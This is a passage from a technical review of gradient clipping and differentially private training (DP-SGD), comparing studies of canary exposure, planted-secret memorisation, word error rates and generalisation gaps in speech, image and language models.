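| No clipping | 4.8 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Per-core clipping, C = 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Adaptive per-core clipping | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

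Without clipping, a canary inserted once typically ranked about 700th out of 20,000, and one inserted four times ranked second or third. With the fixed threshold, exposure stayed at 1.0 for up to four insertions. With adaptive clipping, exposure was close to 1.44, the average expected by chance, except perhaps at 8 and 16 insertions.

All 20 canaries scored exactly 1.0, whereas random ranks would have scattered widely. Wang and colleagues found that the clipped model produced no text for these canaries. It probably produced none for the held-out fast clips either, and if all the clips tie, each gets the middle rank and an exposure of 1. The test therefore cannot detect memorisation that is too weak to change the transcript. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of language models, compares the likelihood of the planted code with that of other codes, which can detect slight memorisation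 even when the generated text shows none.

In the 2023 study, per-example clipping kept exposure at around 1.0 for every number of insertions, while per-core clipping protected slightly less well when there were more insertions. This is expected, because one canary can add at most 1/512 of the clipping threshold to the averaged gradient under per-example clipping, but up to 1/128 under per-core clipping with groups of four.

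### Errors on ordinary speech

Per-example clipping reduced memorisation the most but gave the worst transcripts, so memorising less is not enough to improve a model. The table shows word error rates from the 2023 study, in percent.

| Model | No clipping | Per-example clipping | Per-core clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million weights | 4.44 | 4.95 | 4.57 |
| 600 million weights | 4.00 | 4.09 | 3.87 |

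Per-core clipping helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one. It also ran at almost full speed on the larger model, at 1.96 steps per second.

The 2024 study repeated the comparison for the larger model with three runs per setting. On test-other, the part of LibriSpeech with noisier recordings, per-core clipping lowered the word error rate from 3.99% to 3.80%, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.04 points. On the cleaner recordings of test-clean, the rate fell from 1.93% to 1.87%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs.

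Wang and colleagues chose the threshold of 2.5 from five candidates based on the test-other error of a model 20 times smaller, which could bias the results in favor of the clipped model. However, the adaptive version has no threshold to choose, and it also reached 3.80%.

They then measured the error on training data to see whether clipping reduces overfitting:

| | Training error | Reported gap |
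|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1.17% ± 0.18 | 3.00 ± 0.16 |
| Per-core clipping | 1.34% ± 0.18 | 2.63 ± 0.15 |

Training error rose while test error fell, as typically happens with regularisation, and Wang and colleagues conclude that per-core clipping acts as an implicit regulariser. Pascanu and colleagues did not see this effect when they clipped recurrent networks.

The evidence for this is thin. The rise in training error, 0.17 points, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The gaps also don't match the paper's other results. Adding each gap to its training error gives test errors of 4.17% and 3.97%, but the paper reports 3.99% and 3.80% on test-other, possibly because these figures come from the best point in each run and the gaps from the end. The discrepancy is almost the same with and without clipping, so it has little effect on the estimated reduction in the gap, 0.37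 points. Nearly half of that reduction comes from the rise in training error.

Most of the gap is probably not overfitting, because the training error comes from clean recordings, while the test errors implied by the gaps are close to those on the noisier recordings. When both errors come from clean recordings, the gap is only 0.76 points without clipping and 0.53 with it.

### Voice search and rare words

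Wang and colleagues also tried per-core clipping on three larger-scale recognisers trained on Google voice searches, mostly with transcripts from another model. The table gives word error rates for ordinary searches and for two of the five test sets of rare words.

| Model | Ordinary searches | Rare words from maps | Rare words from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 13.0 → 12.7 | 14.8 → 12.8 |
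| A1 | 3.8 → 3.7 | 14.2 → 12.2 | 15.6 → 15.5 |
| A2 | 3.7 → 3.6 | 10.3 → 9.9 | 16.1 → 14.1 |

Clipping lowered the error in 14 of the 15 comparisons across the five sets. The error rose only for model A2 on words from YouTube, from 20.1% to 20.3%. Two recognisers of another design also improved on ordinary searches, the English one by 0.1 points and the French one by 0.3.

Clipping did not noticeably suppress rare but useful examples here, though it could easily have suppressed them along with the bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that it mainly reduces the influence of extreme outliers, such as noisy recordings, music and foreign speech. They do not report training errors or the spread between runs for the voice-search models, so the improvements could come from better optimisation as easily as from less overfitting.

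### The dragger account

Wang developed the outlier idea into a theory of why micro-batch clipping helps. In this theory, some examples, called draggers, slow training at certain stages. An example may be a dragger early in training and useful later, so clipping at every step is more flexible than deleting data beforehand.

The theory assumes that each example's gradient is a dragger with probability ε, and otherwise is the average ordinary gradient plus symmetric noise with variance σ². Draggers are at right angles to ordinary gradients and at least c times as long as the average ordinary gradient. The adaptive rule gives every group's gradient the same length, so a group whose gradient is long because of a dragger loses more of its influence.

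Wang measures progress by the smallest average gradient length reached in T steps, which should approach zero as training settles. For plain SGD, the limit on this length shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), and draggers only make the constant larger. For micro-batch clipping with groups of b examples, the limit is

σ / ( (√b · ε − √(ε(1−ε))) · (1 + c) ) + K/√T

where K doesn't depend on T. The second term shrinks faster than the limit for plain SGD. After 10,000 steps, 1/√T is 0.01 and 1/T^(1/4) is 0.1. The first term is a constant bias that remains however long training runs, so clipping pays off only when this bias is small. Wang uses it to explain why only some group sizes help.

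The explanation does not fit the experiments well. The theorem requires ε to be at least 1/(b + 1), so for groups of four at least a fifth of all the clips must be draggers, which seems like a lot for recordings of people reading aloud. At exactly a fifth, the bias is infinite. The bias also shrinks steadily as b grows if c stays the same, so the best group would be the whole minibatch.

An intermediate group size would be best only if c fell as the groups grew. Wang estimated c using canaries as stand-ins for draggers, and found values of 6.18, 5.74 and 4.42 for groups of 1, 4 and 512. But these values are the length of ordinary gradients divided by the length of canary gradients, and c in the theorem is the inverse ratio. The inverted values rise from 0.16 to 0.23, which favours large groups even more. The canaries also had much shorter gradients than ordinary examples, so they are poor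 models of the long outliers that clipping is supposed to suppress.

Wang acknowledges that the measured change is too small to offset the effect of b, even with the ratio as published. At ε = 0.3, the bias for groups of 512 would be about 36 times smaller than for groups of four. The assumption about right angles has better support. Across 100 random pairs, the gradients of a canary and an ordinary clip were much closer to perpendicular than the gradients of two ordinary clips.

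The speech model's word error rates for the three group sizes, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Group size | test-clean | test-other |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1.93% | 3.99% |
| 1 | 2.40% | 4.86% |
| 4 | 1.85% | 3.80% |
| 512 | 1.94% | 4.03% |

With groups of 512, the whole minibatch is one group and the threshold equals the length of its own gradient, so the rule changes nothing. That row effectively repeats training without clipping, and its small difference from the first row shows how much results vary by chance. With groups of one, the threshold is the length of the shortest of 512 individual gradients, which is extremely tight. The fixed threshold in the 2023 study raised the error much less, so the poor result for single examples may be due more to the threshold than to the group size.

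Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve draggers. When gradients have heavy tails, clipping each example's gradient before averaging gives a better estimate of the true average. Their convergence limit also contains a constant term, which shrinks as the minibatch grows. Ignoring constant factors, a minibatch of 64 makes this term 64 times smaller if the gradients have finite variance, and 16 times smaller if only their 1.5th power has a finite average.

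Nobile and Grohs also trained a language model with 124 million weights using gradient accumulation, in which the hardware processes a large minibatch in pieces and adds up the gradients. Engineers usually clip only the final sum. Clipping each piece's gradient, a form of micro-batch clipping, improved training with almost no overhead. They did not test memorisation, so this is evidence only about training performance.

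### Images, and text from several sources

Wang tested adaptive micro-batch clipping, with groups of 32, on an image classifier trained from scratch on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.3%, a large gain for such a small change, but the paper reports neither training accuracy nor the spread between runs for this experiment.

Results were mixed for T5, a language model that Wang trained further on the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. One task, ReCoRD, supplies about 80% of the training examples.

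| Task | Training examples | No clipping | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 101,000 | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| WiC | 6,000 | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| MultiRC | 5,100 | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| RTE | 2,500 | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| WSC | 554 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| COPA | 400 | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| CB | 250 | 97.8% | 95.6% |

Clipping raised the average weighted by task size by 0.1 points but lowered the equally weighted average by 1.1 points. It improved accuracy on the largest task and lowered it on six of the other seven. When the model trained on ReCoRD alone, clipping raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 84.8%. Wang concludes that the method can treat small domains as draggers and advises against using it on unbalanced data from several sources. The rare-word tests did not reveal this risk, perhaps because all the voice searches came from similar data.

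### Planted secrets in language models

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested clipping on four language models with one to two billion weights. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) for three passes. The data included 800 planted secrets, which were email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between 1 and 50 times each. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether its answer contained the secret. The table gives the share of secrets they recovered without clipping and with per-example clipping at C = 1, averaged over three runs.

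| Model | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64% → 2% | 95% → 39% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% → 41% | 94% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% → 0% | 8% → 6% | 62% → 83% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 0% | 46% → 45% |

Clipping delayed memorisation in LLaMA and Gemma-2 but did not prevent it. A secret with 50 copies appears 150 times over three passes through the training data, and clipping limits its influence separately each time. In Gemma-3, clipping increased the share of secrets recovered at 50 copies by 22 percentage points, several times the standard deviation between runs. Noor and colleagues recovered no secrets from any model when they added calibrated noise to the clipped gradients, as DP-SGD does.

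They also measured how much lower the loss was on planted secrets than on similar secrets the models had not seen, which amounts to a generalisation gap for the canaries alone. Clipping reduced this gap from 0.36 to 0.21 in LLaMA but only from 0.64 to 0.59 in Gemma-2, and in Gemma-3 the gap rose slightly with clipping.

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, clipping raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.7% in LLaMA, from 74.6% to 78.3% in Gemma-3 and from 54.1% to 63.9% in VaultGemma. Gemma-2 barely changed. VaultGemma gained the most, though clipping hardly changed how many of its most repeated secrets leaked. Gemma-3 became more accurate on new sentences but also leaked more of its most repeated secrets, which would make sense if clipping had helped it learn more from the same three passes over the training data.

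## Training with clipping and noise together under differential privacy

DP-SGD, which kept the secrets planted by Noor and colleagues from leaking, uses enough clipping and noise to provably limit what the weights reveal about any one example. The limit follows the definition of differential privacy introduced in 2006.

### The guarantee and the algorithm

Take two training sets S and S̃ that differ in one example. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

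P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S̃) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from the random choices during training. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is 1.105, so changing one example can make a result at most about a tenth more likely. The factor is 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8. δ allows for rare failures, and Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be smaller than 1/n. When δ is zero, researchers call the guarantee pure.

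Each step of their algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick every training example independently with probability b/n, which gives a minibatch of b examples on average.
2. Apply per-example clipping with threshold C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation sC to every component of the sum, and divide by b. The number s is the noise multiplier.
4. Move the weights by η times the result, in the opposite direction.
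5. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Adding or removing one example shifts the sum by at most C, which is 1/s standard deviations of the noise, whatever the network or the data. The random choice in step 1 strengthens the guarantee, because any given example is not used in most steps. The bound on the total privacy loss also depends on the accounting method. For b/n = 0.01, s = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues' method gives ε = 1.26 after 100 passes through the data, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier theorem.

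### From privacy to a small gap

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) studied much the same problem as Russo and Zou, in which an analyst keeps choosing new questions after seeing answers from the same data. They also wrote down a link between privacy and overfitting that specialists already knew. For a loss between 0 and 1, the link can be shown in three steps.

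1. The expected loss on an example z is the average, over all thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t.
2. Privacy limits each of these probabilities, so E[ℓ(A(S), z)] ≤ e^ε · E[ℓ(A(S̃), z)] + δ.
3. Since the loss is at most 1, the two expected losses differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

This is uniform stability, so the expected gap is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Ignoring δ, the bound is 0.105 at ε = 0.1 and reaches 1 at about ε = 0.69. At ε = 8 it is 2,980, which guarantees nothing about an error rate, since a gap between error rates can't exceed 1. For pure privacy, a tighter version of step 3 gives (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which stays below 1 but is already 0.76 at ε = 2 and 0.9993 at ε = 8.

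These limits apply to the average over many runs. For pure privacy, Dwork and colleagues proved a version for single runs. With 7,200 examples and ε = 0.05, the gap exceeds 0.1 in at most one run in a hundred.

Privacy also limits the mutual information I(S;W). Any two training sets differ in at most n examples, so replacing them one at a time changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^(nε). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses this to show that a pure guarantee limits the information to nε nats. For independent examples and small ε there is a better count. The chain rule splits I(S;W) into one term per example, and each term is at most the relative entropy between the results of two runs that differ in that example, which is at most ε²/2. With R = 0.5, Xu and Raginsky's theorem then gives

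expected gap ≤ √( 2 · 0.25 · (nε²/2) / n ) = ε/2

or 0.05 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 the nε count is the smaller of the two, and it limits the gap to 2. The size of the training set cancels in both cases, so more data at the same ε does not tighten the limit. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* likewise finds, by a simple argument, that pure privacy implies generalisation only if ε shrinks as n grows.

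DP-SGD has δ above zero, which weakens the link between privacy and mutual information. According to *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011), a procedure can satisfy the definition with a small ε and an exponentially small δ while its output still carries information close to n about its input. One solution is a stricter definition that suits Gaussian noise and does limit mutual information, such as that in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). Another is Steinke and Zakynthinou's set-up of real and ghost examples, where the only unknowns are the coin tosses that decide which are which. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) tightens their result for private procedures. Ignoring δ, the weights reveal no more about each toss than a hint that is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Such a hint carries 0.0012 nats at ε = 0.1 and 0.33 nats at ε = 2, out of a possible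 0.69, and the corresponding limits on the generalization gap are 0.05 and 0.81.

*From Privacy to Generalization* (Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia, 2026) computed limits of this type for networks trained with DP-SGD. It used max-information, a worst-case counterpart of mutual information, calculated from the privacy settings alone. On MNIST, a network with 1.2 million weights had a training error of 16.4%, and the theorem limited its error on new data to 24.8%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 13.2 million weights had a training error of 78.2% and a limit of 84.8%. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is wrong 90% of the time, so the limit is informative, but the noise that made it possible also left the network misclassifying most images. Lampert and colleagues say that their bounds are often loose and should not guide practitioners.

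### What private training costs

Abadi and colleagues compared ordinary training with private training at δ = 0.00001 on two image datasets. For CIFAR-10, they first trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public, then trained only the remaining layers privately. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 95% | 97% | 98.3% |
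| CIFAR-10 | – | 67% | 73% | 80% |

On MNIST, training and test accuracy stayed close together when the network was trained with differential privacy. Without it, the gap widened with more passes through the data, although the non-private network was still the most accurate. The proof does not explain the small gap at ε = 8, because at that value it allows almost any gap.

The noise in these runs can be larger than the gradient. In the MNIST network at ε = 2, the noise on the averaged gradient of the first layer's 60,000 weights has a norm of about 6.5, while clipping limits that gradient's norm to 4. Training still works because the gradients tend to point in similar directions from step to step and the noise does not.

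Deeper networks trained from scratch need even more signal. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De et al., 2022) used large minibatches and several altered copies of each image, and reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The method in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reaches 82.96% at the same ε, but its guarantee covers only the images, while DP-SGD also protects the labels.

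A small experiment shows the exchange between gap and training error most plainly. Khatri (2017), in *Preventing Overfitting in Deep Learning Using Differential Privacy*, built a two-category dataset in which half of the 200 input values were pure noise, and trained a small network ten times, each time on a different tenth of the data. Khatri's test figures cover all ten tenths, including the one that the network trained on. Taking that tenth out of the averages gives these results:

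| Training | Training error | Error on unseen data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0% | 41% | 41 points |
| DP-SGD, s = 2 | 31% | 43% | 12 points |
| DP-SGD, s = 8 | 33% | 44% | 11 points |
| DP-SGD, s = 40 | 45% | 48% | 3 points |

Even the weakest noise removed about 70% of the gap between training and test error, but the test error still rose slightly because the training error rose by more than the gap shrank. At s = 40 the gap almost vanished, but the network had learned almost nothing, and its error was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

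The largest test so far is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Each step averaged the gradients of about 518,000 sequences with s = 0.61, so the length of the noise vector added to the averaged gradient was less than 4% of the clipping threshold.

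Google tested for memorisation by giving the models 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether they produced the next 50. Every earlier non-private Gemma model reproduced some of the text, while VaultGemma reproduced none that the test could detect. The privacy guarantee is weaker than ε = 2 for repeated passages, because the training data could contain the same document up to seven times and each copy counts as a separate sequence.

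*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) then measured VaultGemma's factual accuracy. The researchers had the model write Wikipedia articles and counted the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The last two rows below come from that paper, and the others come from Google's own tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
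|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing everyday descriptions) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| True claims, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| True claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it could not have seen the science articles, which date from after 2020. VaultGemma had probably trained on them and still did no better than GPT-2. None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of private training, because Gemma 3 is newer and Gemma 2 2B has twice as many weights. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma and also beat it on both kinds of article. Google does not report a training loss to compare with the test loss, so VaultGemma's generalisation gap is unknown.

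DP-SGD reduces accuracy less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, but the model may learn nothing. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it had not seen. On AI topics, 32.9% of its claims were true before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with DP-SGD, 33.8% were true at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8.

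### Which part does the damage

DP-SGD both clips gradients and adds noise, and few studies vary the two separately. In one that does, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of an imaginary country. They kept the clipping threshold at 1 and raised the noise multiplier from 0 to 1.

With clipping and no noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once in each pass. At s = 0.1, a fact had to appear more often (the paper gives both 7 and 30 times per pass). At s = 0.5 it had to appear 60 times, and from s = 0.7 the model learned none of the facts, however often they appeared. In this experiment, the noise limited what the model learned. There were only five facts at each frequency, and no run without clipping, so the experiment does not measure how much clipping alone reduces learning. Noor and colleagues found a similar result with planted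 secrets, where clipping alone did not stop the models from memorising the most repeated ones.

The weakest noise here, s = 0.1, corresponds to ε = 1,311. No theorem about the generalization gap gives a useful bound at that value, but the noise still changed which facts the model could learn.

Clipping and noise also harm optimisation in different ways. The noise has mean zero, so a shrinking learning rate averages it out, but averaging does not remove the bias that clipping can cause. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2026) proves that SGD with both still converges if the clipping threshold is larger than the greatest possible distance between a minibatch gradient and the true gradient. The result concerns convergence to a minimum of the loss and does not address generalisation.

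In private training, raising the clipping threshold C also increases the noise, which is s times C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. In the analysis of *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), the part of the test loss that comes from the privacy noise grows with the square root of the number of training steps.

### Does good performance need memorisation?

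*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) gives a reason why private models should do worse even with perfect tuning. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example. A kind that appears once in the training set is about as common among new examples, and the model can learn it only from that single case.

Suppose a tenth of all images belong to 5,000 rare kinds, each accounting for one image in 50,000, and there are ten possible labels. A training set of 50,000 images will contain no examples of about 37% of the rare kinds. A network that memorises every rare image it sees makes no training errors and gets about 3.3% of new images wrong, all from the kinds missing from its training set. A network that learns nothing about the rare kinds gets about 9% of both training and new images wrong, so it has no gap between training and test error but makes almost three times as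 many mistakes on new images.

Differential privacy limits how much a network can memorise individual training examples. If a network trained without a particular image would guess its label with probability 0.1, a network trained with it can give the right label with probability at most 0.1 · e^ε + δ. Ignoring δ, this limit is 0.11 at ε = 0.1 and 0.27 at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the definition allows near-certain memorisation.

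Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training many networks on random subsets of image datasets. An example counts as memorised if networks that trained on it label it correctly much more often than networks that did not. Removing the memorised examples from the training set lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of randomly chosen examples.

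If memorisation helps models with rare examples, private training should reduce accuracy most for small groups. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found this in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. Their gender classifier was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap. Clipping without noise helped speech recognisers with rare words but lowered accuracy on small tasks in mixed text data.

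However, not all memorised examples are useful. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic et al., 2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. It scored memorisation of an image-caption pair by how much better a model trained on the pair matches it than one trained without it. The 500 pairs with shuffled captions scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs.

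Training on five captions and five generated versions of each image, instead of one of each, lowered the average memorisation score from 0.438 to 0.417. ImageNet accuracy, measured with a simple classifier on top of the model, rose from 63.1% to 64.8%, an increase of less than twice the spread of about 0.9 points in each figure. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the numerical representation of the captions during training also lowered memorisation and raised accuracy. None of these models used gradient clipping or differential privacy, so the results show only that memorisation can fall while accuracy rises.

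The removal experiment by Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues is their most useful one for Feldman's argument. Removing the 100 most memorised pairs and retraining raised accuracy sharply. Somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, removing memorised pairs became worse than removing random ones. They think that the most memorised pairs mostly have wrong captions and harm the model, while the next most memorised are unusual but correct images that help it with other unusual images. DP-SGD applies the same limit to both kinds of pair.

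## Whether the gain comes from less overfitting or from better optimisation

Private training usually shrinks the generalisation gap but raises the training error by more, so test error rises. In ordinary training, clipping or noise often improves test results, and the rival to the information-theoretic explanation is that both mainly help the network fit the training data. Clipping may prevent steps that undo earlier progress, and noise may help a stuck network make progress, as it did for the badly initialised networks of Neelakantan and colleagues. In that case, training reaches a lower loss on both the training data and new data.

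Because the population loss is the training loss plus the gap, the two explanations lead to different predictions:

| If the gain comes from | Training loss | Gap | Benefit when training uses each example once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less overfitting | Same or higher | Smaller | Little or none |
| Better optimisation | Lower | Same or larger | Remains |

Once a network fits its training set almost perfectly, the training loss no longer helps distinguish less overfitting from better optimisation. Any improvement on new data then narrows the gap between training and test loss, whatever caused it. Two runs can also reach the same training loss at different weights and have different gaps.

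### Per-example clipping on CIFAR-100

Nobile and Grohs report both training and test accuracy. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 passes over the training data with momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each step.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 81.0% | 58.0% | 23.1 points | 119 min |
| Minibatch clipping, C = 15 | 81.2% | 58.8% | 22.3 points | 122 min |
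| Per-example clipping, C = 45 | 88.9% | 64.6% | 24.2 points | 162 min |

Per-example clipping raised test accuracy by 6.7 points and training accuracy by 7.8, so the gap between them grew by about one point. Better optimisation would produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite in speech models, where training error rose slightly and test error fell. Without clipping, the network's validation accuracy stayed below 59% throughout, while with per-example clipping it passed 60% after 40 passes, so the difference was not only in training speed.

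Minibatch clipping hardly differed from no clipping because it shortened only about 0.13% of the gradients. Nobile and Grohs suggest that a few examples had very large gradients, which per-example clipping controlled. The table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs, but the difference of almost seven points is large.

### Why a cap on step length speeds up training

The learning rate that gradient descent can safely use depends on the curvature of the loss. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (2019) found that the curvature varies greatly during training and tends to be high where the gradient is large. *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (Lobanov and Koloskova, 2026) reports that in one of those experiments, which trained a recurrent network on text, the curvature was up to 1,000 times smaller at the end of training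 than at the start. The 2019 paper therefore used a limit on the curvature that grows with the gradient, κ₀ + κ₁‖g‖, in place of the constant κ that standard analyses assume.

The loss eʷ + e⁻ʷ, with a single weight w and its minimum at 0, satisfies this condition with κ₀ = 2 and κ₁ = 1. At w = 10 the gradient is about 22,000. A fixed learning rate above 0.00091 would move the weight past −10, where the gradient is even larger, and training would diverge. A rate of 0.0009 avoids this, but it is so small for the flat region near the minimum that getting within 0.001 of the minimum takes about 4,200 steps. With η = 0.25 and clipping at C = 4, no step is longer than 1. The weight moves from 10 to 1 in nine steps, then roughly halves its distance to the minimum at each step, and is within 0.001 after 19 steps in total.

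The difference between clipping and a fixed learning rate grows without limit as the starting point moves further out, and the 2019 paper proves that clipping can converge arbitrarily faster. The example has no training data, so its gain can't come from less overfitting.

Heavy-tailed gradients provide a second reason. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) identified them as one cause of plain SGD's poor results on attention models, the family that includes modern language models. Their method, which clips each component of the gradient with its own changing threshold, did better in both pretraining and fine-tuning the language model BERT.

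If the variance of the gradients is infinite, SGD without clipping may fail to converge. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) proves how fast clipped SGD converges on smooth convex losses when the probability that the noise vector is longer than x falls as 1/x^α. After K steps, the main error term is proportional to 1/K^((α−1)/α), up to logarithmic factors. Halving this error takes eight times as many steps at α = 1.5 and four times as many at α = 2. The clipping threshold has to grow with the planned number of steps, in proportion to K^(1/α). If it stays fixed, clipping leaves an error that more steps cannot remove.

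That remaining error comes from the bias of clipping, which moved the solution from 5 to 1/3 in the earlier example with training values 0, 0, 0 and 20. The bias arises because different examples have different best weights. In a network that can fit every example, all the gradients shrink to zero together, so clipping eventually stops changing them. Lobanov and Koloskova prove that minibatch clipping then converges almost as fast as it would with exact gradients. Their proof requires the mean squared length of the examples' gradients to be at most ρ times the squared length of the full gradient, and the minibatch to contain at least 72(ρ − 1) examples, or 144 when ρ = 3.

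This result is evidence against the idea that clipping alone prevents memorisation. Under these conditions, a network large enough to fit the wrong labels in its training set can still fit them when trained with clipped gradients.

### Training on the whole dataset at once

Removing minibatch noise completely is a more direct way to separate the effects. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, computing each step's gradient from all 50,000 images. The main experiments used random crops and flips of the images.

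| Training | Steps | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer | 3,000 | 0.0353 | 87.36% |
| Full batch, longer, clipping at 0.25 | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| Full batch, longer, clipping and penalty | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |

Full-batch training was unstable, and its loss repeatedly jumped and recovered. Clipping didn't remove the jumps, but it cut the final training loss to about a twentieth, matching SGD. As with minibatch clipping, clipping the full-batch gradient couldn't reduce an outlier's share of it. It only acted as a smaller learning rate whenever the gradient was large.

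The gain seems to come from more than better optimisation, because clipping also narrowed the gap between training and test error. Every misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, so the training loss of 0.0353 without clipping means that at most 5.1% of the training images were wrong on average. The gap in error rate was therefore at least 7.5 points without clipping and at most 6.2 with it. Geiping and colleagues also found that the loss surface around the final weights was flatter with clipping, so steadier training seems to have reached different weights that generalise better.

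Clipping left full-batch training 1.9 points short of SGD at the same training loss. Geiping and colleagues closed this difference with a penalty on the gradients of small blocks of images. They split the training set into m fixed blocks and minimised

L(w) + (η/4) · (1/m) Σⱼ ‖ḡⱼ‖²

where L is the training loss and ḡⱼ the average gradient of block j. Earlier mathematical work had derived this expression as an approximate description of what minibatch SGD minimises. If two blocks have gradients 1 and −1, the full gradient is zero and plain full-batch training stops. The penalty is still positive there, so it keeps pushing the weights towards places where each block's own gradient is small.

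The average of ‖ḡⱼ‖² equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the block gradients, which is a form of gradient dispersion. So the penalty lowers a quantity closely related to the one in Wang and Mao's trajectory term, and the gap shrank while the training loss barely changed. This lends some support to the idea that disagreement between examples matters for the gap. Accuracy with the penalty was 94.70% at the original learning rate and 95.54% at twice that rate. With the doubled rate and smaller blocks of 32 images, it was 95.68%.

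The changes that improved full-batch training did not help SGD. Clipping and the penalty together lowered its accuracy to 93.23% in a single run. Adding random noise to full-batch training did not make up for the lack of minibatches. In the 300-step setting, accuracy was 75.42% without added noise, 61.41% with one simple form of noise, and 79.25% with noise proportional to the gradient.

Geiping and colleagues then also removed the random crops and flips, which makes training deterministic once the starting weights are set. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 89.17%, compared with 90.07% for SGD with a retuned learning rate and 84.32% for SGD with the default one. Training can therefore give good results on new images without random steps, although Pensia and colleagues' bound requires them.

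### Less noise, lower training loss, more errors

Minibatch noise can shrink the gap even though a penalty can replace the noise. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at each of several minibatch sizes. Larger minibatches have less noise. For each size, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one with the best test accuracy.

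| Minibatch size | Passes through the data | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

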